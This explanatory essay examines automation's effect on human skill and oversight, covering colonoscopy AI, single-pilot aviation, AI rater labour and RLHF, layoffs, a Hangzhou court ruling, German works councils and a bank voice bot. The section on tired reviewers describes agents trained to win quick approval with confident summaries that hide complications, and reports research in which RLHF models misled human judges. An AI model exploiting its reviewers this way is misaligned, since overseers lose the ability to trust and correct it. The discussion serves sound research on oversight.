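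Some loss of unaided skill could be a price worth paying. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the US veterans' health service gave AI to randomly selected hospitals, and their detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while it fell slightly elsewhere. Suppose AI adds 4 percentage points when it is on, and that doctors who are used to it do 6 points worse when it is off. If a share *f* of procedures takes place without AI, the average change is

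4(1 − *f*) − 6*f* = 4 − 10*f*,

which is positive as long as *f* is below 40%. The two figures come from different countries, so this is only an illustration. But a hospital that rarely switches its AI off would probably come out ahead, even if deskilling explained the whole Polish result. The danger is greater where the doctor's main job is to catch the software's mistakes. The veterans' service has since bought the devices for all its hospitals, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, so it no longer has a group without AI for comparison.

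### Two pilots in every airliner

In normal commercial operations, two pilots always fly a large airliner together, a staffing minimum that manufacturers want to relax. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), they argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps, given new procedures and training. The same technology could eventually allow a single pilot for the whole flight.

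EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to research both ideas and test whether a reduced crew could be as safe as two pilots. The work included EASA's experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator. *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) quotes the report as saying that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (AFM, 2025) lists hazards including a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot watches for the other's mistakes.

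This conclusion puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers but doesn't establish how much more dangerous a single pilot would be. EASA paused its work on new rules in 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would first need systems to manage workload and monitor the pilot's health, among other things. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

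American regulators have been stricter with much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration withdrew permission for some Cessna Citation business jets to fly with one pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later it was considering another way to restore the permission (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

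A second pilot helps most with problems that rarely affect both pilots at once. If each pilot nodded off for 1% of the cruise, a pilot flying alone would leave the aircraft unwatched for that 1%, but two pilots whose lapses were unrelated would leave it unwatched for only 0.01%. The real benefit is smaller because the two have often worked the same hours. In a survey of about 7,200 European pilots, more than three-quarters reported "microsleeps" on duty (Daleo, 2026, *Survey: 3 in 4 European Pilots Report Sleeping on Duty*). The survey came from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in keeping two in the cockpit.

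Lost skill, like shared fatigue, can affect both pilots at once, because both get less practice when they fly with the same autopilot. If one pilot has a heart attack, the other can still land the aircraft with most of its automation working. But both may be out of practice in the same way when the automation fails.

### What pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested pilots' manual control and mental skills separately. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose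 minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

Manual skill can fade too. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish colonoscopy researchers compared their result with Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

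Both groups worked under the same two-pilot rule, so the comparison suggests that a protected role does not preserve skill without practice. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Flying less accurately in a simulator also does not necessarily mean flying dangerously. Still, this is better evidence for the effect of lost practice than the Polish study, because the doctors in that study had lost so little practice.

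### Ways to keep people in practice

Simulators let people rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to stage. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator could teach how a process generally behaves, but that teaching fast reactions required a realistic one. Neither kind can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended training in general strategies. Airline pilots already take regular simulator checks, and the weaknesses in both pilot studies appeared despite these checks. Checks that test only manual control would also miss the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest.

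Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots supports this indirectly, but it doesn't show how much manual flying is enough. Pilots would probably also need to navigate without the map display now and then, since steering by hand while the computer tracks the route exercises only part of the skill.

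For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled sessions without AI and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. The measured results are mixed. Doctors in Poland and Japan both regularly worked without AI, but unaided detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan. At the 4-point benefit assumed above, switching AI off for one procedure in ten would lower average detection by 0.4 points, a modest loss if the practice preserves their skills. The European endoscopy society advises hospitals to track detection before, during and after they introduce AI. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues explain in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that this advice rests on expert opinion because prospective studies were lacking.

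An employer could also plant known errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures the reviewer's catch rate, which ordinary records seldom show, but nobody appears to have tested whether planting errors preserves skill in colonoscopy or flying. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a pharmacist catches 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points.

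Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. In the pharmacy example, with software that is wrong 1% of the time, a pharmacist who became more suspicious and changed 3% of its correct decisions instead of 2% would introduce 99 more errors in every 10,000 prescriptions, almost as many as the 100 the software makes.

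## The people who rate and check AI outputs

Unlike pharmacists, radiologists and pilots, who work with finished software, raters judge an AI's answers while a company is still training it, so their mistakes can become part of the model. Most raters have little job security. If employers get better information from people they have to keep, the difference should be visible in rating work, but hardly anyone has looked for it.

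### How ratings train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and its developer then adjusts it using human feedback. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reposts an article in which a rater for Google's Gemini and other products describes the usual task. She read a prompt and two answers, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rated it for any violations.

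People can't rate every answer a model might give, so the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score. If *g* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−*g*)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, the score that fits their choices is about 1.39 higher for A than for B. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually also penalise the main model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because it could otherwise find strange answers that score well but no person would like.

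A few raters can have a large effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained models using feedback from about 40 contractors. People preferred one of these models' answers to those of a model without this training that was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI had screened the contractors, but they still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

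### What careless ratings do to the signal

Suppose an attentive rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and a share *c* of raters don't pay attention. If the inattentive raters choose at random, the better answer wins 0.8(1 − *c*) + 0.5*c* of the comparisons. If they all choose the answer that sounds more fluent, and the better answer is the less fluent one, it wins only 0.8(1 − *c*).

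| Share of inattentive raters | Better answer wins, if they choose at random | Better answer wins, if they choose the fluent one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 71% | 56% |
| 40% | 68% | 48% |

Random error weakens the signal. If 30% of raters guess, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, and the developer needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer is better. The ranking stays correct, though, so the developer can compensate by paying for more comparisons.

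Collecting more ratings can't fix a shared preference for fluency. Once more than 37.5% of raters choose by fluency, a worse but more fluent answer wins most comparisons, and additional ratings only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. Smaller shares also distort the results. When 30% of raters choose by fluency, a better answer that is also more fluent wins 86% of comparisons, more than it would if all raters were careful. The reward model therefore learns to reward fluency for its own sake, and the main model learns to produce more fluent answers.

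### Employees, contractors and crowd workers

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, recruits its own "AI tutors", while its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Google's raters can be several steps removed from Google. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, describes about 1,400 who worked for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, under a contract with Google. Some came through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work.

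Other raters move from project to project through companies such as Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer called Katya who had lost work to ChatGPT. Mercor hired her to write model answers and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Such insecure work could easily produce tired raters.

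Crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have even weaker ties to whoever uses their labels. They take small tasks from many clients and are paid by the task.

The best picture of American conditions comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers by the union AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, usually unpaid. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. These are workers' own accounts, collected by a union that campaigns for them, and nobody compared them with the ratings those workers produced.

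### The 2025 layoffs and what followed

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, according to Fraizer. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* relayed a report by WIRED that more than 200 people working on Gemini and Google's AI search summaries had lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic. Some heard that their project was winding down, while others thought they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions. Google was reportedly developing an AI system to rate answers, but it wasn't clear whether the system was ready to replace the raters, so we can't tell how many of these workers AI replaced.

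That same month xAI laid off at least 500 people, about a third of the team that labelled data for Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cited Business Insider. xAI told them it no longer needed most generalist tutors, and announced publicly that it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. According to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, it promised to pay the workers until their contracts ended or until 30 November but cut off their access to its systems immediately. That gave them little chance to pass on what they knew about Grok's faults.

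In early 2026 xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians to train Grok. It laid off more staff in March, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'*, and by June it had paused hiring specialists. That month an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, took charge of the training team, which still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

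In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google employees, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Contracted raters would find such protections harder to win. Fraizer points out that even if GlobalLogic's workers negotiated a contract with their employer, Google could cancel its contract with GlobalLogic. A replacement restriction that binds only the supplier doesn't prevent the client from ending the arrangement.

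Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published how accurate its ratings were before and after the cuts. At xAI, accuracy may have improved if specialists took over questions that generalists had been judging without knowing the subject.

### Evidence on what makes ratings good or bad

Some of this human feedback comes from language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten summaries of medical papers. The researchers estimated from typing patterns and writing style that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, though the sample was fewer than 50 texts. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30%, which fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use a language model and made copying and pasting harder.

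Those figures are now old, and they concern writing rather than choosing between answers. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects. One saw colleagues use AI "all the time" and said it was the quickest way to lose the job. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. These accounts don't include a rate, but they show that the threat of instant dismissal hasn't stopped workers from using AI.

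Raters who consult the same chatbot also share its mistakes, so their errors behave more like the preference for fluency than like random guesses.

Another contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. In the example above, someone who reverses an attentive rater's choices lowers the better answer's share of wins twice as much as someone who guesses, but one such person among 500 would lower it only from 80% to 79.9%. Sabotage becomes a serious problem if resentment is widespread, and 36% of the workers in the union's survey believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

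An employer needs to be able to remove people who rate dishonestly. A replacement restriction needn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover dismissal for misconduct. But rules that make every dismissal slow could keep dishonest raters in their jobs for longer.

Higher pay alone may not improve the quality of people's work much. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that people did more tasks when each task paid more, but did them no better. Bonuses tied to quality can work where extra effort improves the result, as *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found for proofreading. The evidence for training is more encouraging. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) found that screening workers and teaching them the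 task made their labels more accurate.

Expertise matters too, though using more raters can sometimes make up for a lack of it. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) found in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* that it took an average of four non-expert labels to match one expert when judging the emotion in headlines. This works when raters' errors are independent, so it would work less well for a wrong medical answer that every non-expert finds convincing.

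These studies involved simple tasks, and most are more than ten years old. They didn't test job security itself, but they support paying for careful work and training, which an employer may be more willing to do for people who will stay.

Raters can also improve a system by reporting unclear instructions, and GlobalLogic seems to have made that harder. In January 2025 union members used the company's chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, according to Fraizer, GlobalLogic banned social channels during working hours. It later told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy. Ricardo Levario, who helped circulate the survey, lost his job the day GlobalLogic's head of human resources answered his whistleblower complaint. In Fortune (2025), he said that workers who pushed for better conditions were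 "intimidated or fired".

This is the opposite of the voice that Hirschman's argument predicts when an employer can't leave. But it is one company's dispute, and the complaints were mainly about pay and conditions. It shows how workers without job security could lose the means to report a fault in the ratings, but not that any fault went unreported.

No published study appears to compare raters who are protected from replacement with raters who are easy to drop. Comparing xAI's tutors with GlobalLogic's contractors wouldn't answer the question, because the two groups rated different models under different instructions, and both lost jobs. A company could test the effect of job security by offering one-year contracts to a random half of its raters, then giving all of them the same mix of ordinary tasks and tasks with known answers. It should count reports of faulty guidelines as well as rating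 errors, since the main benefit of job security may be that raters are more willing to report problems.

### The Hangzhou ruling

The Hangzhou court's ruling against an AI layoff concerned a worker whose job was to check AI. Zhou, whom the courts identified only by his surname, joined a Hangzhou technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He matched users' queries with language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. He also verified the models' answers, according to Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*.

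Language models then took over his work. The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, where the panel ruled the dismissal unlawful. The company took the dispute to a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published its decision against the company in April 2026.

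The company relied on a provision that allows dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind a contract. Such a change is typically something like a merger or a relocation, and the court held that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify. The company had also failed to show that it could no longer carry out the contract, and the pay cut made its offer of another job unreasonable. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reasoned similarly in the case of a map data collector, holding that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk on to its employee.

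Both decisions limit dismissals by making them more expensive, but neither established that a person must check the models' output. Zhou had asked for more compensation, and the courts "supported a compensation package", according to Swezey (2026) in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*. A company can pay compensation and still leave the checking to AI. By the court's reasoning, it might also avoid liability by moving a checker to a suitable job at similar pay, which would keep the person employed but leave no one checking the output.

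The cost may still deter some replacements. The company's original offer was worth about twelve and a half months of Zhou's salary, so replacing him even with free software would have saved no money for about a year. That deterrent applies whether the software checks better or worse than Zhou did. The court had to decide who should bear the cost of automation, and the published accounts don't compare his error rate with that of the models that replaced him. The ruling could therefore help users, harm them or make no difference to them.

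### When tired reviewers train the system

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, whose argument about lost skill came up with Bainbridge's, add a reason to worry about reviewers' approvals. They describe a "potential oversight feedback loop" in AI agents, which ask people to approve plans and actions as they work:

1. A tired or disengaged reviewer approves quickly, as long as the explanation sounds fluent.
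2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and uses it to train or evaluate the agent.
3. Training favours plans that win quick approval, such as confident summaries that leave out complications.
4. These plans are harder to scrutinise, so the next reviewer pays less attention.

In the earlier example, this would mean that *c* grows with each round of training. If smoother plans raised the share of inattentive reviewers from 30% to 40%, the signal would favour the worse plan instead of the better one. This could happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues write that the rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

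Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as an argument, and nobody appears to have measured all of it in a working system, but there is some evidence for the third step. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to difficult questions, before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people became 24 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers on a reading task and 18 points more likely on a programming task. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers then became less attentive, as they would have to for the loop to continue.

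Developers can break the loop by checking approvals against other evidence, such as a test that fails after a reviewer has accepted a coding agent's work, or a delayed complaint that reveals a bad purchase. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals in this way before training on them. They also suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on each decision while approving just as often. They warn that employers could use such records to judge staff, which would give reviewers with insecure jobs a reason to leave each case open for longer without reading it. Job security might make these measurements more accurate, but it would not stop reviewers from getting tired.

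### The case for feedback from AI

An AI grader doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same instructions to millions of answers at low cost. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare answers using a written list of principles, and trained a reward model partly on its choices. People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. When they trained models to summarise text, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time with AI feedback and 73% with human feedback, a difference too small to matter. In a test of harmless dialogue, people judged 88% of the answers harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. These results are strong evidence that human ratings are not always better, at least for tasks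 like these. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results probably understate what AI graders can do now.

AI feedback has become common enough that Mitchell and colleagues doubt whether human feedback can remain a reliable corrective. But their argument partly supports the shift to AI feedback. If human fatigue is the weak point in the loop, AI graders remove it because they don't get tired.

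The remaining problem is that graders can share the same errors. Three independent raters who are each right 71% of the time will produce a correct majority about 80% of the time. Asking the same AI grader three times adds much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) also found that models tended to score their own writing above other text that people rated equally good. A model trained on such a grader's choices could shift towards the kind of writing the grader favours, much as a model trained on hurried people's ratings shifts towards fluency.

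Software developers can often avoid the problem because they can run the code and see whether it works. For work without such a test, like financial analysis or advertising, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed standards for a good answer, according to 凤凰网. An AI grader can then apply one expert's standard to thousands of answers, so the company needs fewer people to compare answers and more subject experts.

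A rule that froze the number of generalist raters would therefore protect human jobs in the part of the work where AI feedback has done best. The company would still need people to judge a random sample of answers without seeing the AI grader's verdict, because otherwise it couldn't find the mistakes the grader makes consistently. Zhou's old job of verifying answers was similar, but the ruling in his favour didn't require that anyone keep doing that work.

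## Workplaces where staff must be consulted: German works councils and an Australian bank

The Hangzhou court made a company pay for replacing an employee with AI, but only after the company had done it. German law gives staff a say earlier, through their elected works councils. A council can't forbid an employer to automate, but it can make replacing people slower and more expensive. The best evidence on how employers respond comes from factories that installed industrial robots. Evidence about AI is thinner, but in a 2025 dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, staff exposed a mistake in the bank's plan in time to save 45 jobs.

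### What a works council can do

German employees may elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but many never do. About 41% of German workers had one in 2015, according to figures cited in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). The share was 9% in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89% in those with more than 500.

The council's powers depend on what the employer wants to do. These are the main powers under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), published by the Federal Ministry of Justice.

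| Employer's plan | What the council can do | Can the employer go ahead without its agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss someone | Object, after the employer has consulted it | Yes, but the person may keep the job while a court decides |
| Introduce technology that monitors staff | Withhold agreement | Only if a conciliation committee sides with the employer |
| Change how people work, including with AI | Comment on the plans and call in an AI expert | Yes |
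| Change jobs so that staff lack the skills for them | Share the decision on training | Yes, but the committee can settle the training |
| Cut a large part of the workforce | Negotiate over the cuts and compensation | Yes, but the committee can impose compensation |

Under the act, a dismissal is void if the employer never consulted the council. An employer who has consulted it can dismiss the person even if the council objects, so the council's power is weaker than the veto Findeisen and colleagues describe, which only a labour court can overrule. If the council objected on a permitted ground and the employee sues, the employer must usually keep the employee on until the case ends. One permitted ground is that the person could stay after a reasonable amount of retraining, which gives the employer a reason to consider retraining first.

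The power over monitoring may matter more for AI. The act covers devices "designed to monitor" staff, but Germany's Federal Labour Court applies it to any equipment suitable for monitoring, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). Courts have applied it even to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. Most workplace AI records who used it and when, so a council can probably demand an agreement before the employer switches it on.

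A council could use this power to protect people who review AI outputs. Cigna scored doctors on how many denials they cleared, and an insurer in Germany would probably have needed its council's agreement to do the same. But the power exists to protect employees' privacy, and a council could also use it to block records that would show reviewers approving outputs without checking them.

None of these powers guarantees that anyone keeps a job. TikTok's moderators in Berlin had a works council, and they received severance pay.

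### Who stayed when the robots arrived

Findeisen and colleagues studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Because plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paying, they paired each production worker at a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker at a plant that had never used any. The two workers had the same industry and type of occupation, similar pay and experience, and plants of similar size that either both had a council or both lacked one. The sample contained 17,721 workers at 718 plants, all of whom had been at their plant for at least two years before the robots were installed.

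The outcome of most interest was retention, the chance that a worker was still at the same plant. To find out whether councils changed the effect of robots on retention, Findeisen and colleagues calculated

(robot plants − other plants, with councils) − (robot plants − other plants, without councils),

where each term is a change since the year before adoption. The subtraction inside each pair of brackets leaves the effect of the robots, and removes anything that affects all plants with councils, such as generally lower turnover. Subtracting the second bracket from the first then leaves the difference that councils make to that effect.

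In plants with councils, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if their plant adopted robots, while plants without councils had no such gain. This is a large difference, since about 12% of all the workers had left their plant after three years.

Many who left found other work. Among workers at plants without councils, robots reduced the chance of having any job after three years by only about 1 percentage point, though by about 3 points for those aged 55 or over. Robots also lowered the wages of routine manual workers who stayed at plants without councils, but not at plants with them.

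Councils raised retention only where employers could easily replace people. Findeisen and colleagues compared vacancies with job seekers in each plant's area and occupations, and found the effect only in the quarter of plants where job seekers were most plentiful. Where labour was scarcer, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their workers, because employers who would struggle to hire replacements already had good reason to keep their staff.

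If AI follows the same pattern, a replacement restriction will change little for workers who are hard to replace, such as breast radiologists, and more for content moderators and people who rate AI answers. The pattern also fits the view, drawn from Hirschman's work, that employers listen to staff with scarce skills even without a law. But as AI becomes able to do more of a job, the people who do it may become easier to replace, and a rule that made no difference at first could start to matter.

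### Better robots and more training

Findeisen and colleagues also compared plants with and without councils that had adopted robots for the first time, allowing for differences in size, industry, age and the share of highly skilled staff. Plants with councils trained more of their workers, especially in the year the robots arrived and the year before. They were also more productive, measured by value added per worker (value added is roughly the value of a plant's output minus what it spends on materials and services).

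| Lead of plants with councils | Before adoption | During adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in training | 4.9 points | 14.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Value added per worker | 12% | 16% | 30% |

Plants with councils had about as many robots per worker as other plants, but their share of "cage robots", which are large, powerful machines that work behind a fence, was 17 percentage points higher. Around the time they adopted robots, plants with councils hired fewer new people and relied more on existing staff, but their total employment changed much as it did at other plants.

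The proposed explanation begins with the cost of displacing people. Suppose a machine would do the work of ten people and leave the company €200,000 better off before dismissal costs. If dismissing them costs nothing, the company buys the machine. If severance, delays and legal disputes cost €30,000 a person, the company would lose €100,000, so it doesn't buy. A machine that brings in €900,000 is still worth buying. Economists call the first kind "so-so" automation, because it displaces many people for a small gain in productivity. A company that bears the cost of displacement buys less so-so automation and, as Streeck would predict, has more reason to train the people it expects to keep.

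The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on retention. If councils made employers reject so-so robots, plants with councils should have adopted robots less often, but Findeisen and colleagues found no sign of that. Perhaps those employers bought better robots instead of none. Alternatively, plants with councils may have been better managed to begin with, and good managers choose better machines and train people to use them.

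The comparison also rests on fewer than 300 observations in each period. The estimates from before adoption are so imprecise that the true leads could already have been as large as they were later, so we can't be sure that either one grew. Oliver Schlenker, one of the researchers, said that councils "ensure that suitable robots are installed" and that staff get adequate training, according to *Technologisation*, a summary from ZEW, the institute where he works. However, the study itself describes these plant comparisons as patterns rather than causal effects.

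The retention result is stronger but not conclusive. It held when Findeisen and colleagues allowed for plant size and for other investments made at the same time, such as in computing. But councils were not randomly assigned to plants. Employees have to organise to get one, and a workforce that can do that may also protect its jobs in other ways.

Neither result measures safety, because the study has no data on accidents, defective products or faults that workers noticed. Higher productivity doesn't show that a plant was safer either, because a cage robot gets much of its advantage from working where no person can get in its way. Plants with councils kept more people, but those people didn't necessarily supervise the robots.

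The explanation has a further gap when applied to AI, because a company judges software by its own profits. If it must pay to displace people, it will reject software that is barely more profitable than they are. This will tend to keep out inaccurate systems when their mistakes cost the company money, as defective car parts do. But a very inaccurate system can still be profitable enough to adopt if its mistakes harm other people instead. Michigan's fraud software brought in tens of millions of dollars in penalties, enough to cover a great deal of severance pay.

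### AI in companies with councils

In 2025, the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, surveyed managers at 440 German companies about AI by telephone. All the companies had at least 50 employees and a works council. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports that 62% used AI in their regular operations, up from 50% in the previous year's survey.

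Managers whose companies had become more productive by using AI explained what they did with the gains, and they could give several answers.

| Use of the productivity gains | Share of these companies |
|---|---|
| Improving products and eliminating errors | 82% |
| Reducing overtime | 70% |
| Creating more challenging jobs | 68% |
| Reducing the intensity of work | 47% |
| Cutting staff | 40% |

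The first row is encouraging, because many of the deployments described so far lacked staff with time to look for errors. But it records what managers told interviewers. A manager can easily say the time is used to improve quality, and nobody checked whether errors fell. The row also combines better products with fewer errors, so a company that spent all the time on new features would count.

Every company surveyed had a council, so the survey can't show whether companies without one would have cut more staff or fixed fewer errors. It does show that companies with a council don't always involve it. Only 53% of the councils said they were involved when the company introduced new technology, and 35% said they were involved in planning it, although the law requires employers to consult them while plans can still change. Employees themselves took part in planning at 32% of companies. Changes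 are easiest at that stage, and the people who do the work may know which cases the software will get wrong.

Councils may also lack the knowledge to use their rights. In 2025, only 37% of council members at companies with AI said that management had told them enough to understand it, up from 25% a year earlier. Only 17% of councils had used their right to an outside expert at the company's expense. In 28% of cases, the council and management disagreed about what counted as AI. Agreements specifically about AI are still uncommon, but the number of companies with one rose from four to 31.

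Researchers could use this variation to compare the error rates of the same kind of software in companies that involve their councils early and similar companies that don't. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, due to run until September 2028, may answer part of the question. It combines company records with new employer surveys to find out how works councils affect the kind of AI that companies adopt and how they use it. Its published plan mentions productivity, skills and job quality but not errors.

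### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, added an AI "voice bot" to its customer phone line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist if necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also confirmed callers' identities and told them their balances, according to MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*. In late July the bank confirmed to Reuters (2025) that it was cutting 45 jobs as it moved some tasks to AI.

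The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Finance Sector Union members who answered the phones said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to take calls. The union asked for the call figures. When the bank did not provide them, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the union's account in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

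The bank reversed the job cuts in August, before the next hearing. It told Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologised to the 45 employees, who could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

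The bank's claim about the bot and the staff's account of the phones could both have been true. Suppose the bot handled 2,000 calls a week that people used to answer, while customers began making 3,000 more. The bot would be working as promised, but staff would still have 1,000 more calls a week to answer. To judge whether it could do without 45 people, the bank needed to look at the calls that still reached staff, not just the calls the bot handled. Neither side appears to have published the actual call volumes, so we don't know how large the increase was.

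The bank had the call records and was paying for the overtime, so the staff's data was no better than its own. But the staff had a reason to challenge the conclusion, and their union could take the challenge to a tribunal. Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a dismissal is a genuine redundancy only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job and has met any duty to consult set out in the workplace agreement. Rising call volumes were therefore a legal problem for the bank as well as a practical one.

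This is a good example of staff getting a mistake corrected quickly. The bank reversed its decision within about a month, far sooner than Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings. But the bank might have found the error without the union once customers were waiting longer. Other companies have rehired people they replaced with AI, and Information Age gives the payments company Klarna as an example. If the bank would have found the error anyway, the dispute spared customers a period of bad service and saved the bank the cost of hiring again.

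The mistake was also about staffing rather than the bot's answers. Nobody has published how often the bot misunderstood callers or sent them to the wrong specialist, before or after the reversal. Keeping 45 people made it easier for callers to reach someone who could correct such errors, but the case provides no evidence that the errors became less common.

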